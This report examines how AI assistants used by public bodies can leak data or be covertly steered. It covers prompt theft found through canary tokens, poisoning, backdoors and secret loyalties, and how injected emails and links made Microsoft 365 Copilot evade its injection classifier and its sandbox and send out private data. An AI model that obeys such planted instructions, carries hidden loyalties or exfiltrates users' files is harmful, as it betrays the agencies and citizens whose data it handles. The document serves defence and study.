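# Keeping AI tools from leaking confidential data and from being secretly steered

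## What has to be protected, and from whom

Public-interest AI means AI tools that serve a public purpose, such as government, justice, health care or public information, whoever built them. Most are assistants that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from enormous amounts of text and then produce text. Many public bodies buy these tools ready-made. The US International Trade Commission, for example, found only commercial products to report in its *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases*, including Microsoft's Copilot for summarising meetings, sorting email and writing first drafts.

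An agency in that position needs its suppliers to keep its information secret (confidentiality) and to return answers that nobody has tampered with (integrity). The *information security* entry in the glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, quotes US law, which defines confidentiality as "preserving authorized restrictions on access and disclosure" and integrity as "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". The law adds availability, meaning that a system works when people need it. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on threats to US national security, points out that vendors protect availability themselves because they lose money during outages.

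Confidentiality in AI covers what users type, what the system replies, the training data and the weights, which are the numbers set by training that determine how a model behaves. Banerjee and Aarne describe integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications", so a change that the company hides from its customers is a failure of integrity even if the chief executive authorised it.

### The path of one request

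Suppose a caseworker in a benefits office uploads a claimant's file to an AI assistant and asks for a summary. The caseworker's browser handles everything in plain text, and so does any browser extension with permission to read the page. *Artificial Insecurity*, by the digital rights organisation Access Now, recounts how researchers at the security firm Koi found that extensions from Urban Cyber Security, many of which advertised "AI protection", had collected the prompts and answers of eight million people. The company passed the data to brokers. Access Now describes only copying, but an extension with the right permissions could also rewrite the answer on the screen.

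Next, the application assembles the prompt, which is everything sent to a model in one request, including attached documents. Its operator puts a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user usually never sees, before the caseworker's words. The operator can therefore read the file, and can change the answer by editing those instructions. It may also store the conversation, which can then be exposed by mistake. In January 2025, according to Access Now, Wiz Research found a database belonging to the Chinese company DeepSeek that was open to anyone on the internet and contained users' chat histories and secret keys. Someone with no access to the application can also interfere, just by sending the office a document. If the claimant's file contains a line phrased as a command, the model may wrongly treat it as an instruction. This is called prompt injection.

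Several companies may process the data sent to a single AI product. By default, Copilot runs OpenAI's models on Microsoft's own machines. Since June 2026, according to Berry (2026), an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, some Copilot requests can go to machines that OpenAI operates. Anthropic, another developer, also processes requests as Microsoft's subprocessor, a company that handles data on Microsoft's behalf and under its contract. Microsoft states that when Word, Excel or PowerPoint use Anthropic's models, the processing takes place outside its EU Data Boundary, the zone in which it commits to keeping European customers' data. According to Topedia's *Reminder* (2026), a notice to administrators, the Anthropic option was unavailable in government and sovereign clouds as of January 2026, and on by default for most commercial customers outside Europe. Which companies process the claimant's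 file can thus depend on the type of contract and on a setting the caseworker has never seen.

Some customers reach a model through a reseller, also called a relay or router, which offers many models through one account, often at a lower price. Encryption does not keep the reseller out, because it protects text only between the two ends of a connection, and the reseller is one of those ends (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *What the Middleman Delivers*). The reseller decrypts the request before sending it over a second encrypted connection to the next company, so it has the plain text and can edit the instructions, substitute a cheaper model or alter the answer.

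*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 paid and 400 free routers and found nine that added malicious code to their responses. The researchers also planted canary tokens, unique fake secrets whose use reveals that someone has read them, and 17 routers used the fake cloud credentials. Wu and colleagues looked at 20 services closer to what a public office would buy, chosen largely from those with public prices and ordinary card or PayPal payment. They confirmed no injected content in 3,332 responses, but four services returned commands for software tools that the request had explicitly switched off. Five reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the fragments of text by which providers bill) than the official service did for identical requests.

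The clean result on injection is weaker evidence than it looks. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router can do its rewriting only when a chosen keyword appears, or only on the hundredth request, so an auditor with a limited set of test questions sees only good behaviour. Comparing answers also cannot expose a relay that returns every answer correctly but keeps a copy.

The inference provider, at the end of the chain, is the company that runs the model on its computers and answers requests to it. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, which describes the company's own cloud system, explains that a large model needs a request in unencrypted form to work on it. The provider therefore has to see the text, which can then leak by accident. A software update may log more than it should. A load balancer, which spreads incoming requests over many servers, may record thousands of them while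 engineers look for a fault. An administrator rescuing a server during an outage may copy user data along with everything else.

Contracts limit what the provider may do with the text. OpenAI promises not to train its models on business customers' data by default. Its terms let it keep requests and answers sent through its programming interface for up to 30 days, according to clauses recorded by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks such documents. Another clause, in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Enterprise Privacy*, lets authorised employees and specialised outside contractors access the stored data. Customers with a qualifying use can ask for zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to store prompts and answers once a request is finished. Apple observes that outsiders generally have no way to verify such a promise.

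The provider also decides which model answers and with what settings, so it can change answers for everybody or for one customer. Answering a question doesn't change the model's weights, so the model retains nothing from the conversation unless the developer later trains on it. The summary then travels back to the caseworker through the same companies in reverse order, each of which can read and alter it.

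A customer can shorten this list of companies by using an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own machines. An agency that does so needs neither a reseller nor an inference provider. For those who still want the cloud, Apple uses a secure enclave, a part of a processor that shields data in use from the machine's own operator, and attestation, a signed statement from the hardware identifying the software it is running. The user's device sends data only to machines whose statement matches a published version. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes attested hardware for routers as well. Both remedies protect the text and the software that handles it, but an enclave will still run a model that the developer, or someone who tampered with the developer's data, has trained to mislead.

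### How developers make a model, and who can alter it

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers build a model in stages, and several companies sometimes split the stages between them. The people with access change from stage to stage.

| Stage | What happens | Who can alter the result |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Developers gather text from across the internet, clean it and filter it | Anyone who publishes text that passes the filters; the staff who choose sources and filters |
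| Pre-training | The model learns general patterns from billions or trillions of examples, over weeks or months | Staff with access to the training code and machines; a supplier of computing power, if the developer rents it |
| Post-training | The developer trains the model further on chosen examples, and rewards the answers it wants | Staff; contractors who write or rate examples; to a small degree, users whose ratings feed back into training |
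| System integration | A company adds the system prompt, content filters, web search and other tools | The company that builds the application |
| Deployment and updates | A company offers the system to users and keeps revising it | Whoever can replace the weights or edit the system prompt; for an open-weight model, anyone who retrains a copy and passes it on |

Banerjee and Aarne consider the main danger to be data poisoning, which means planting material in training data to change how a model behaves. An outsider can attempt it before pre-training by putting text on the public web. They cite a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who in 2025 placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used for its R1 model, giving users a way around the model's safety rules. But an outsider cannot tell whether the text will survive filtering or have the intended effect. Post-training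 data is mostly private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider, who can study the filters first and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne also suspect that companies check this data less strictly because they expect attacks to come from the internet.

Editing a system prompt requires no model training. Replacing the whole set of weights with a doctored one is cruder. To guard against it, Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums, which are short fingerprints that change whenever the file changes. A matching checksum proves that the file is the one the developer released, but it doesn't show what the developer put in it.

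### Bias, backdoors and secret loyalties

Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its work, from subversion, which makes it work for someone else. Ordinary performance tests tend to expose sabotage. Subversion comes in three forms.

Systematic ideological bias is the least hidden of them. Banerjee and Aarne give the example of a model that favours the Chinese Communist Party whenever the subject comes up. Evaluators can find such a slant by repeatedly asking about politics, though Banerjee and Aarne concede that it is harder to agree on what a neutral answer would be. A slant can also be unintentional, since a model can pick one up from lopsided training data.

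A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. The trigger might be a phrase, or signs that the model is working on a US government codebase, which cause it to write code with subtle security holes. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so testers who do not know what to look for may never see the fault.

They considered the most serious form to be the sophisticated secret loyalty, in which a model pursues an attacker's interests across all sorts of situations, without a trigger, and adapts to avoid detection. They judged that the models of the time lacked the awareness and independence this requires, but thought later ones might soon have both. An attacker could plant such a loyalty in the same way as a backdoor, and the result would differ because the model is more capable.

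*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* defines a secret loyalty more widely, as a deliberately planted and undisclosed tendency to advance the interests of one principal, meaning a particular person, company or state. The loyalty may be broad or narrow, both in when it becomes active and in what the model does. A narrow one can have a trigger, just as a backdoor does. In the experiment behind *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), the principal was a politician, and the model encouraged violence or sabotage only when a user showed extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. This is a loyalty because somebody in particular gains, whereas a backdoor may simply break things. The wider definition is more useful for public bodies because it covers what people can already build.

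The title of that experiment refers to a black-box audit, in which the auditor can only question the model. In a white-box audit, the auditor can also inspect the model's weights and internal activity. Most customers of a commercial assistant can only do black-box audits, which are far better at detecting open bias than hidden behavior.

### Disclosed influence and covert influence

Every assistant reflects somebody's choices, and many of those choices are public. For example, a developer may publish a content policy that says its assistant won't recommend a candidate in an election. An agency can read that policy before it buys, and journalists can test whether the assistant follows it. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes loyalties by whether they are disclosed. It argues that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with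 an overt loyalty stated in a published document, but that a secret loyalty is designed to escape all three.

In practice the distinction is less clear. A system prompt may carry out a published policy or contradict it, and users can't tell which because they don't see the prompt. Banerjee and Aarne note that news networks and social media platforms already enforce editorial lines on their staff and users, and that even there the boundary between editorial standards and enforced loyalty is blurred. A workable test is whether people could have found out whose interests shaped an answer, and how, before they relied on it.

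Developers and their staff can steer a model most directly because they choose its data and write its instructions. Junior engineers have hands-on access that attracts little notice. Executives can often override security controls and present an unusual request as a business need. Owners and investors act through those executives, whom they can appoint, reward or dismiss. Advertisers have a stake in which products and sources an assistant mentions. A state can pressure its own companies through law, licences and contracts. It can reach a foreign company by breaking into the company's network, recruiting an employee or planting text for the company's models to learn from.

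Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers and insiders as moderately likely. They also list terrorist groups and AI systems that tamper with the training of their successors. They do not list advertisers or investors, and they set aside criminals motivated by money because ransomware or stolen weights pay better. That reasoning applies to outsiders who would have to break in, but not to a company that sells influence over its own product or gives it to a shareholder.

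### Why public use raises the stakes

Unlike a private customer, who can switch away from an assistant they distrust, a benefit claimant cannot choose which model summarises their file and may not know that a model summarised it. Errors also spread further in government, where a single product can serve many departments at once.

Officials now use these tools routinely. Banerjee and Aarne cite a survey by the consultancy Ernst & Young in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. According to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun (日本時事新聞, 2026), Japan's Digital Agency surveyed 6,439 officials in August and September 2026 about Gennai, the government's own assistant, and estimated that it saved each user about 1.83 hours a week. If officials once spent some of that time reading files, fewer of them can now notice when a summary leaves something out.

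US agencies other than the Pentagon and the intelligence services must list their uses of AI. According to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), the 2025 list has 3,611 entries, 105% more than the year before, and 1,818 of them are in operation or on trial. *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), an analysis by the think tank Brookings, uses a higher count for 2024 and puts the growth at 69%. Both rates are approximate because agencies fill in the list themselves and do so inconsistently.

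The entries include 17 uses at the Social Security Administration for public services and benefits, 170 at the Department of Justice for law enforcement and 166 at the Department of Veterans Affairs for health care. Outside contractors had taken part in developing 72% of the fully deployed systems whose developers agencies disclosed. Agencies classed 445 uses as high-impact, meaning the system's output is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious consequences. Brookings found that agencies had left out some of the required information about testing, impact assessment, monitoring or appeals for more than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation.

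## What happens to prompts after they are sent: the Dragos test

An official can leak a confidential document with no attacker involved, by pasting it into a public chatbot. Politico reported in January 2026 that Madhu Gottumukkala, then acting head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. CISA's parent department blocked that version for most of its staff. The uploads set off automatic security alerts, and officials opened a review of the possible damage. None of the files contained classified information, and CISA said Gottumukkala had permission to use ChatGPT for a short time under the department's controls. CISA could tell from the alerts that the files had left its network, but not who read them afterwards.

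Some governments have rules against this. Taiwan's cabinet, the Executive Yuan, has barred its staff since October 2023 from giving generative AI any information that is confidential, personal or not yet cleared for release, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a summary by the online community anoni.net. Depending on how secret the material is, staff may use closed models on government premises once someone has confirmed that the environment is secure. In July 2026 Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office told staff not to enter classified or personal data into external or public AI platforms. Taiwan's rule is broader and would have covered contracts like CISA's, which were sensitive but not classified.

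Both rules depend on people recognising sensitive material before they paste it. Raz, Putrevu and colleagues (2026) propose an automatic aid. An organisation hides coded identifiers in realistic documents so that software can recognise them when files enter an AI service.

### What providers keep

How long a provider keeps a document depends on the contract and sometimes on a court. OpenAI normally erases a chat within 30 days after the user deletes it. In May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve logs it would otherwise have erased. She did so because The New York Times, which was suing OpenAI over copyright, wanted to search them for evidence. The order covered consumer accounts and much of the business traffic through OpenAI's API. It excluded ChatGPT Enterprise and customers with zero data retention (ZDR), for whom OpenAI had no logs to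 preserve. The duty to keep new chats ended in late September 2025.

People can also read stored chats. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) used leaked internal documents and real prompts to report that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that those chats could include sensitive personal information.

ZDR would solve both problems, provided the company keeps its promise. But the public learned about the logs from a lawsuit and about the readers from a leak, and an ordinary customer has neither of these ways to check whether the company is keeping it.

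### Two million prompts with bait in them

Dragos, a company that sells security products for industrial systems such as power grids, found a way to test such promises from outside. Its chief research officer, HD Moore, created Metasploit, a tool for simulating break-ins. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026), posted on 19 November, describes how Moore's team sent about two million prompts containing canary tokens to AI services. Liu and colleagues had used the same kind of bait to catch dishonest routers, but Moore's team used far more of it and also caught companies further along the chain.

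The prompts were sent between July and November. Each contained its own web link and credentials, including keys for AWS, Amazon's cloud service. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, the keys were real but belonged to empty accounts that logged every attempt to use them.

Suppose the team sends one such key to one provider, in a single request with ZDR switched on, and never uses it anywhere else. If somebody tries to log in with that key two days later, Dragos can trace the leak to that request and identify the prompt, model, router and privacy setting involved. The key could in theory have leaked from Dragos's own records instead, but then the stolen keys would probably have come from all over the test. The largest group had all gone to a single provider within a few short periods.

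A request may pass through several companies, however, and a single alarm doesn't show which one was responsible, so the team also mapped the routes. It put an image link in each request to record the address of any system that fetched the image and the time it did so. It also sent slightly faulty requests. Each router wraps its own error message around the one it receives from the next company, so the layers reveal the chain. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way. Several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

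An untriggered canary token is much weaker evidence of safety than a triggered one is of theft. The token detects only use, so a thief who copies a prompt but never uses the key leaves no trace. A thief may also wait, and someone opened one of the links 24 days after Dragos sent it. A tester who skipped those few periods in late October would have missed the largest theft. The test is less informative for a public body because cloud keys attract people who want cloud access, whereas someone who steals a claimant's medical history can read or sell it without logging in anywhere. The results are therefore a minimum, and they are better evidence about the theft of passwords than about the theft of personal records.

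### Three break-ins

Attackers had been stealing data from inside three inference providers, the first since mid-July, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). None of them knew until Dragos told them. The providers handled the bait alongside real customers' requests, which Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly copied too.

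In the largest theft, an attacker took a couple of hundred AWS keys that Dragos had sent to one provider, each in a single request, during a few short periods in late October. The attacker got every request from those periods. In some cases the attacker tried the keys within hours, then listed stored files, searched for more passwords and tried to add new users to keep access. Altogether, the stolen keys produced tens of thousands of requests to Amazon's systems. On 1 November the same attacker started using ARTEX, an AI-driven hacking tool, but only to check that the keys still worked. A single rented server used secrets from two of the providers, so this attacker seems to have broken into both.

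The provider had rejected some of the stolen requests before any model saw them. Dragos concludes that the attacker was copying traffic at the point where it entered the provider's systems. KBY Technologies points out that this would be before the provider applied its retention settings. If that is right, the provider could have fully kept its ZDR promise and still lost the text. Dragos's conclusion is an inference from the pattern of stolen keys, and the provider has not confirmed it.

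At the other two providers, some of the stolen requests carried the ZDR flag. Either the companies had stored requests they had promised not to store, or the attacker copied the requests as they passed through. In the second case, as Moore wrote, "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside." A stricter contract wouldn't help then either, though it might if the companies had stored the requests.

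Dragos benefits commercially from alarming security results, so outside confirmation matters. Together AI, which hosts open-weight models, confirmed one leak. According to its disclosure of 21 November, relayed in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026), the company had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing, mostly on four days in June and July, and kept them in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in the company's public code. Together's automated scanning caught the mistake, but an outsider had already downloaded the samples, searched them for passwords and tested what turned up. Five of the tested credentials were canary tokens from Dragos.

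Dragos has not named its three providers, so it is unclear whether Together is one of them. Unlike in the October theft, the outsider in this leak took stored copies. A company that keeps no copies can't lose them in this way, and Together has since made ZDR the default for new accounts. Together was still checking whether the samples contained real credentials or sensitive personal information.

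### Resellers who read the prompts

Other leaks required no break-in. In one online marketplace for AI models, which Dragos didn't name, each request goes to the seller with the lowest price. Dragos found that some sellers had turned on request logging and were collecting whatever customers sent. The sellers it traced appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac on home broadband in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed the login attempts by hand.

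The same Mac tested several AWS keys. The Hacker News reports that Dragos had sent one of them through a different router, which was quietly forwarding part of its traffic to the marketplace. Prompts from that router's customers could therefore have been sold there even if the customers had chosen to avoid the marketplace. The router's operator has told Dragos that the forwarding has stopped.

*Dragos Canary Study*, a post by McDaniel (2026), reports that one seller also added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. That is enough room for instructions to recommend a product or leave out a fact. McDaniel works for GitGuardian, which sells software for detecting leaked passwords.

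A reseller that keeps chats can also expose them by accident. *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files* (Abdullahi, October 2026) describes a leak at 302.ai, a platform that sells access to many companies' models. The exposed files included private AI chats and business documents.

### The lab that opened the links

Between July and October, a Chinese AI lab's systems fetched the secret links from more than half of the prompts Dragos sent to the lab's models. The share was about two-thirds for requests marked ZDR or "no data collection", so the privacy settings evidently did nothing to prevent the fetching.

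Dragos could trace the visits to the lab because they occurred no matter which router carried the request. They occurred even when Dragos sent the prompt to an American company that hosts the lab's models. Some hosts had apparently been passing requests on. Faisal reports that Novita, another inference provider, confirmed forwarding some requests for models from MiniMax, a Chinese developer, to MiniMax's own service. Such forwarding defeats the purpose of choosing a host to keep text away from the developer, as some customers may do.

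Moore's post didn't name the lab. A week later, Dragos told Reuters it was MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026). MiniMax had already published a notice on 24 November, acknowledging that an automatic security monitor had extracted links from some forwarded requests, including ZDR requests, stored the links in its logs and opened some of them. The company said it had deleted the links and switched the mechanism off on the forwarding paths it had confirmed. It had found no sign, in the requests it checked, that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

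The explanation is somewhat plausible. Security software often opens links to look for malicious pages, and an automatic process would explain why the visits were so regular. They came two to three days after the prompt. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (Song [송], 2026) gives the delay as 40 to 130 hours, citing an email to customers. That is rather late for a safety check, since the model has already answered by then, but the company could have been compiling a list of dangerous sites.

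Two other observations are harder to explain. After the visits stopped on 22 October, someone using a different cloud service tried to download private code collections that the prompts had mentioned, which a monitor that scans web pages has no obvious reason to do. The attempts also involved only code collections mentioned in prompts for MiniMax's models.

In the second observation, people opened the secret link in a prompt. Twenty-four days after Dragos sent the prompt, the link appeared in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app made by ByteDance. Within two minutes, three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Because Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters of the link, it concluded that whoever posted the link had a stored copy of the full prompt. This conclusion goes a little further than the evidence. MiniMax admits to storing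 links, so an employee investigating the complaint could have found the complete link in the security log and shared it with colleagues. Even then, someone could still look up part of a prompt more than three weeks after it was sent. According to The News International, MiniMax commented on neither the Feishu chat nor the attempted downloads.

A link in a prompt can also expose confidential data. Many offices share files through private links that work for anyone who has them. If a caseworker pastes one into a prompt, a monitor that opens the link can fetch the file.

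### Zero data retention in practice

OpenRouter is a router that passes customers' requests to a large pool of outside providers. On 22 November it announced that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints (an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model). According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), researchers had flagged some of these, and the company removed others as a precaution. It notified customers who might be affected and said the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself. It hasn't named the three companies, and KBY Technologies notes that neither side has said whether they are the three that Dragos found.

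OpenRouter itself wasn't breached, but that is only partly reassuring. Its customers had relied on its list of ZDR endpoints, and the size of the withdrawal suggests that the company could not vouch for much of it. A ZDR setting binds the company that receives the request, but the next company in the chain may have made a different promise or may not know that the customer asked for ZDR.

An agency could also easily misread the settings and believe that switching off training prevents storage too. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, switching off training in the account settings excludes providers that train on prompts, but not those that may store them, which OpenRouter allows by default. To exclude those as well, a customer has to change a second setting. A third restricts requests to endpoints with ZDR status.

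OpenRouter now plans to run tests like Dragos's continually, check network paths for undisclosed forwarding, and demand assurances before any endpoint regains its status. This should catch careless providers, but a dishonest one could learn to recognise the test prompts and leave them alone. Realistic prompts would make that harder.

China's rules on generative AI would probably not protect a foreign office that reaches a Chinese model through a router. The rules, in force since August 2023, forbid providers to unlawfully keep identifiable records or pass users' inputs to others, but they apply only to services offered to the public within mainland China.

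### Going direct or running the model in-house

Dragos advises customers to choose their providers themselves, avoid reseller marketplaces and check that privacy settings change where requests go. Buying directly from the company that runs the model removes the routers and sellers and their hidden forwarding.

Going direct still exposes prompts to the provider. Customers of the three breached companies would have lost their prompts even if they had gone direct, and a direct customer of MiniMax would have been dealing with the company whose systems opened the links. Dragos also recorded some large American providers returning to fetch links after a request. One was still visiting a secret link more than two months after a single request to its search service. A search service has good reason to open a link once, but it is less clear why it should keep doing so for two months.

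Customers can limit the damage by keeping passwords and private links out of their prompts. After the MiniMax findings, Atlas Cloud, an American company that resold MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told users to treat any secret they had sent to three of those models as exposed. Users could replace any exposed passwords. Public bodies often can't protect themselves in these ways, because the sensitive information is what they need the model to process. A caseworker who wants a summary of a claimant's file has to send the file, and a leaked medical history can't be replaced. An agency can still plant its own canary tokens among its requests, as Dragos recommends, and treat any use of one as an incident, but this would alert it to a leak only after the leak had happened.

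For such material, the surest way to keep text from these companies is to run an open-weight model in-house. Free programs such as Ollama and llama.cpp make this fairly easy. According to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter*, the cheapest complete machine on Dragos's list, NVIDIA's DGX Spark, costs US$6,950. Dragos thinks that for most teams, self-hosting makes sense only for the most sensitive work. The customer also has to check the settings, because Ollama offers a cloud mode that processes prompts on other people's computers.

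Self-hosting also makes the agency responsible for its own security, which many self-hosters handle badly. In January 2026 the security companies SentinelOne and Censys reported finding about 175,000 Ollama servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Ollama accepts connections only from its own machine by default, but changing one setting opens it to the network, and it doesn't ask for a password. A stranger who finds such a server can use the model at the owner's expense, delete it, or replace it with an altered version under the same name. A small office without security staff could therefore avoid the resellers but expose its model to tampering, and it might well be safer with a carefully chosen provider. A ministry that already runs protected networks has much more to gain from self-hosting.

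## Documents that make an assistant send out files: Microsoft 365 Copilot

Running a model in-house keeps prompts away from resellers and inference providers, but the assistant can still send a file to a stranger if it has access to private files, reads text written by outsiders and can send data out. The programmer Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, calls this combination the "lethal trifecta" and counts a dozen products that had already suffered similar attacks.

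Microsoft 365 Copilot, an ordinary office assistant, can read private data, take in text from outsiders and send data out. It searches the user's mailbox, files and Teams chats for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. Anyone can put text into that mailbox by sending an email. The answer appears in a browser, which automatically loads any image the answer refers to. To load an image, the browser requests a web address, which can contain a secret. Whoever runs the server at that address can then read the secret in its log.

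Prompt injection works because the model receives the system prompt, the user's question and a stranger's email as one stream of text. Developers can mark where each part begins and train the model to ignore commands in the email, but training only makes it less likely to follow them. Older software can protect a database from commands hidden in a web form by checking that each entry has the expected format. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, explain that this doesn't work for prompts because natural language has no fixed format to check. Ordinary emails also often contain instructions. A request to send some figures by Friday is harmless when a colleague reads it, but its wording doesn't show whether the sender meant it for a person or a machine.

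### EchoLeak: an email nobody had to open

Aim Labs, the research team at Aim Security, found the EchoLeak flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. According to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’* (Ravia, 2025), the report Willison was commenting on, an attacker only had to send the victim an email, and the victim didn't have to open it or click on anything. The attack began when the victim next asked Copilot a work question and Copilot retrieved the email as relevant. To make that likely, the team wrote a long email with sections on common office topics, such as leave and the induction of new staff.

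The attacker could obtain anything in the model's context, meaning the text it was processing at that moment. This included the conversation so far, the documents Copilot had fetched for the question, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. The attacker couldn't browse the mailbox at will, but the hidden instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive item in its context.

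Several protections failed. Microsoft uses a classifier, a program trained to recognise injected instructions, to stop them before they reach the model. The team got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI. Copilot also removes links to outside websites from its answers, but it missed links written in a less common but equally valid way. The same gap let through images, which the browser loads without a click.

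The browser had one more safeguard, a content security policy, which lists the sites from which a page may load material. The attacker's site wasn't on the list, but a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it received was. The browser therefore sent its request to Teams, which passed the secret on to the attacker. Copilot normally names the documents behind an answer, but the email also instructed it not to mention the email. The victim would have seen a broken image at most.

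Ravia thinks the main flaw was that an outsider's email could direct what the model did with internal data. The filters and link checks were attempts to contain the consequences.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. The flaw became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral describe changes that remove the overlooked links and images from incoming mail, and report that customers can now keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in some situations. Aim Security rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, and Microsoft said nobody had exploited it. Customers would have struggled to check this themselves, because the stolen data would have left through one of Microsoft's own services. As far as Ravia knows, no administrator setting would have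 prevented the attack.

### SearchLeak: one click on a Microsoft link

In *SearchLeak* (2026), the security company Varonis disclosed a flaw, a year later, that required a single click. Copilot's search page for businesses accepts a query as part of its web address, as many search engines do. Copilot treated the query as a prompt and acted on it as soon as the page opened. An attacker could therefore put a prompt in a link and send it to an employee. Tools that block suspicious links were unlikely to help, because the link led to a genuine Microsoft site.

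The click let the attacker choose what to ask Copilot, whereas EchoLeak depended on what the victim happened to ask. Copilot could search everything the victim was allowed to open, including email, calendar entries and files in SharePoint and OneDrive, Microsoft's document stores. In the demonstration, Varonis took the subject line of an email, which can be valuable because subject lines often contain the one-time codes people use to log in to other services.

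The next safeguard failed because it acted too late. Copilot converts its answers into plain text so that the browser won't run any code in them, but it did so only once an answer was complete. Copilot displays an answer while the model is still writing it, so the browser had already requested the image by then. The content security policy then failed much as it had in EchoLeak. It permitted images from Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's image search would use its own servers to fetch any address.

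Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, again on its own systems. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click*, a notice from Thailand's national cybersecurity team, mentions no reports of active exploitation. Microsoft labelled the flaw critical but scored its severity at 6.5 out of 10, while the US vulnerability database gave it 7.5, according to The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026).

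### Repairs that did not last

On 3 December 2026, the team that discovered EchoLeak, by then part of Cato Networks, published three more ways to steal data from Copilot without the user clicking anything. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents them as a sequel to EchoLeak. All three began with an unread email (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*), and Microsoft's injection filters stopped none of them. They differed in how the data got out.

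One used an image that Bing fetched. The list of approved sites that Ravia published in 2025 already included Bing, and Varonis had used Bing for SearchLeak. Cato reported its findings between 29 July and 20 August 2026, after Microsoft had fixed SearchLeak, so the fix evidently left some route through Bing open. Microsoft closed the new route on 15 November, at least 87 days after Cato's report.

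The other two depended on features that make Copilot more useful. It can create Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files, and the researchers had it save a file with a link that contained confidential data. Microsoft's background processing later opened the link. Copilot can also run small programs in a sandbox that is supposed to have no network connection. The researchers got around that restriction and sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated this last flaw critical and fixed it first, on 17 September.

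Other companies found different routes in the same year. *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate* (Lahav, 2026) shows how one malicious document could give an outsider a continuing connection to a user's Copilot session. The outsider could read each answer before deciding what to ask next, which is much more flexible than using instructions fixed in advance. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, another attack discovered by Varonis. It used malicious links and altered what Copilot remembered between conversations.

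Like Dragos, the companies that reported these flaws sell security products, but Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, SearchLeak, ReLeak and CoSnitch, so there is little doubt that they were real. There is much less evidence of harm. Cato knows of no customers affected by ReLeak, and all the attacks described here are known only from researchers' demonstrations.

### Filters and what providers say about them

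An organisation can add a filter for malicious text without changing how the assistant works. The filter stops crude attacks with little inconvenience to users, but an attacker can keep rewording a message until one version gets through. Ravia adds that good collections of real injections are scarce, which makes it hard to train a classifier to detect them.

Training AI agents on more examples of attacks may not be enough to protect them. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which such training left agents easier to hijack. A large collection can contain the same attack thousands of times in slightly different words, so its size is a poor measure of how many kinds of attack it covers.

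Developers also train the model itself to resist injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) relays scores that OpenAI reported for its model GPT-6 Sol on 7 October 2026. The model scored 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection, the kind that arrives in documents, emails and web pages. If the second figure is the share of attacks that failed, about one in 35 succeeded, and an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and an assistant's other protections might stop the data from leaving. Still, a 97% score is weak protection when outsiders can send as many emails as they like.

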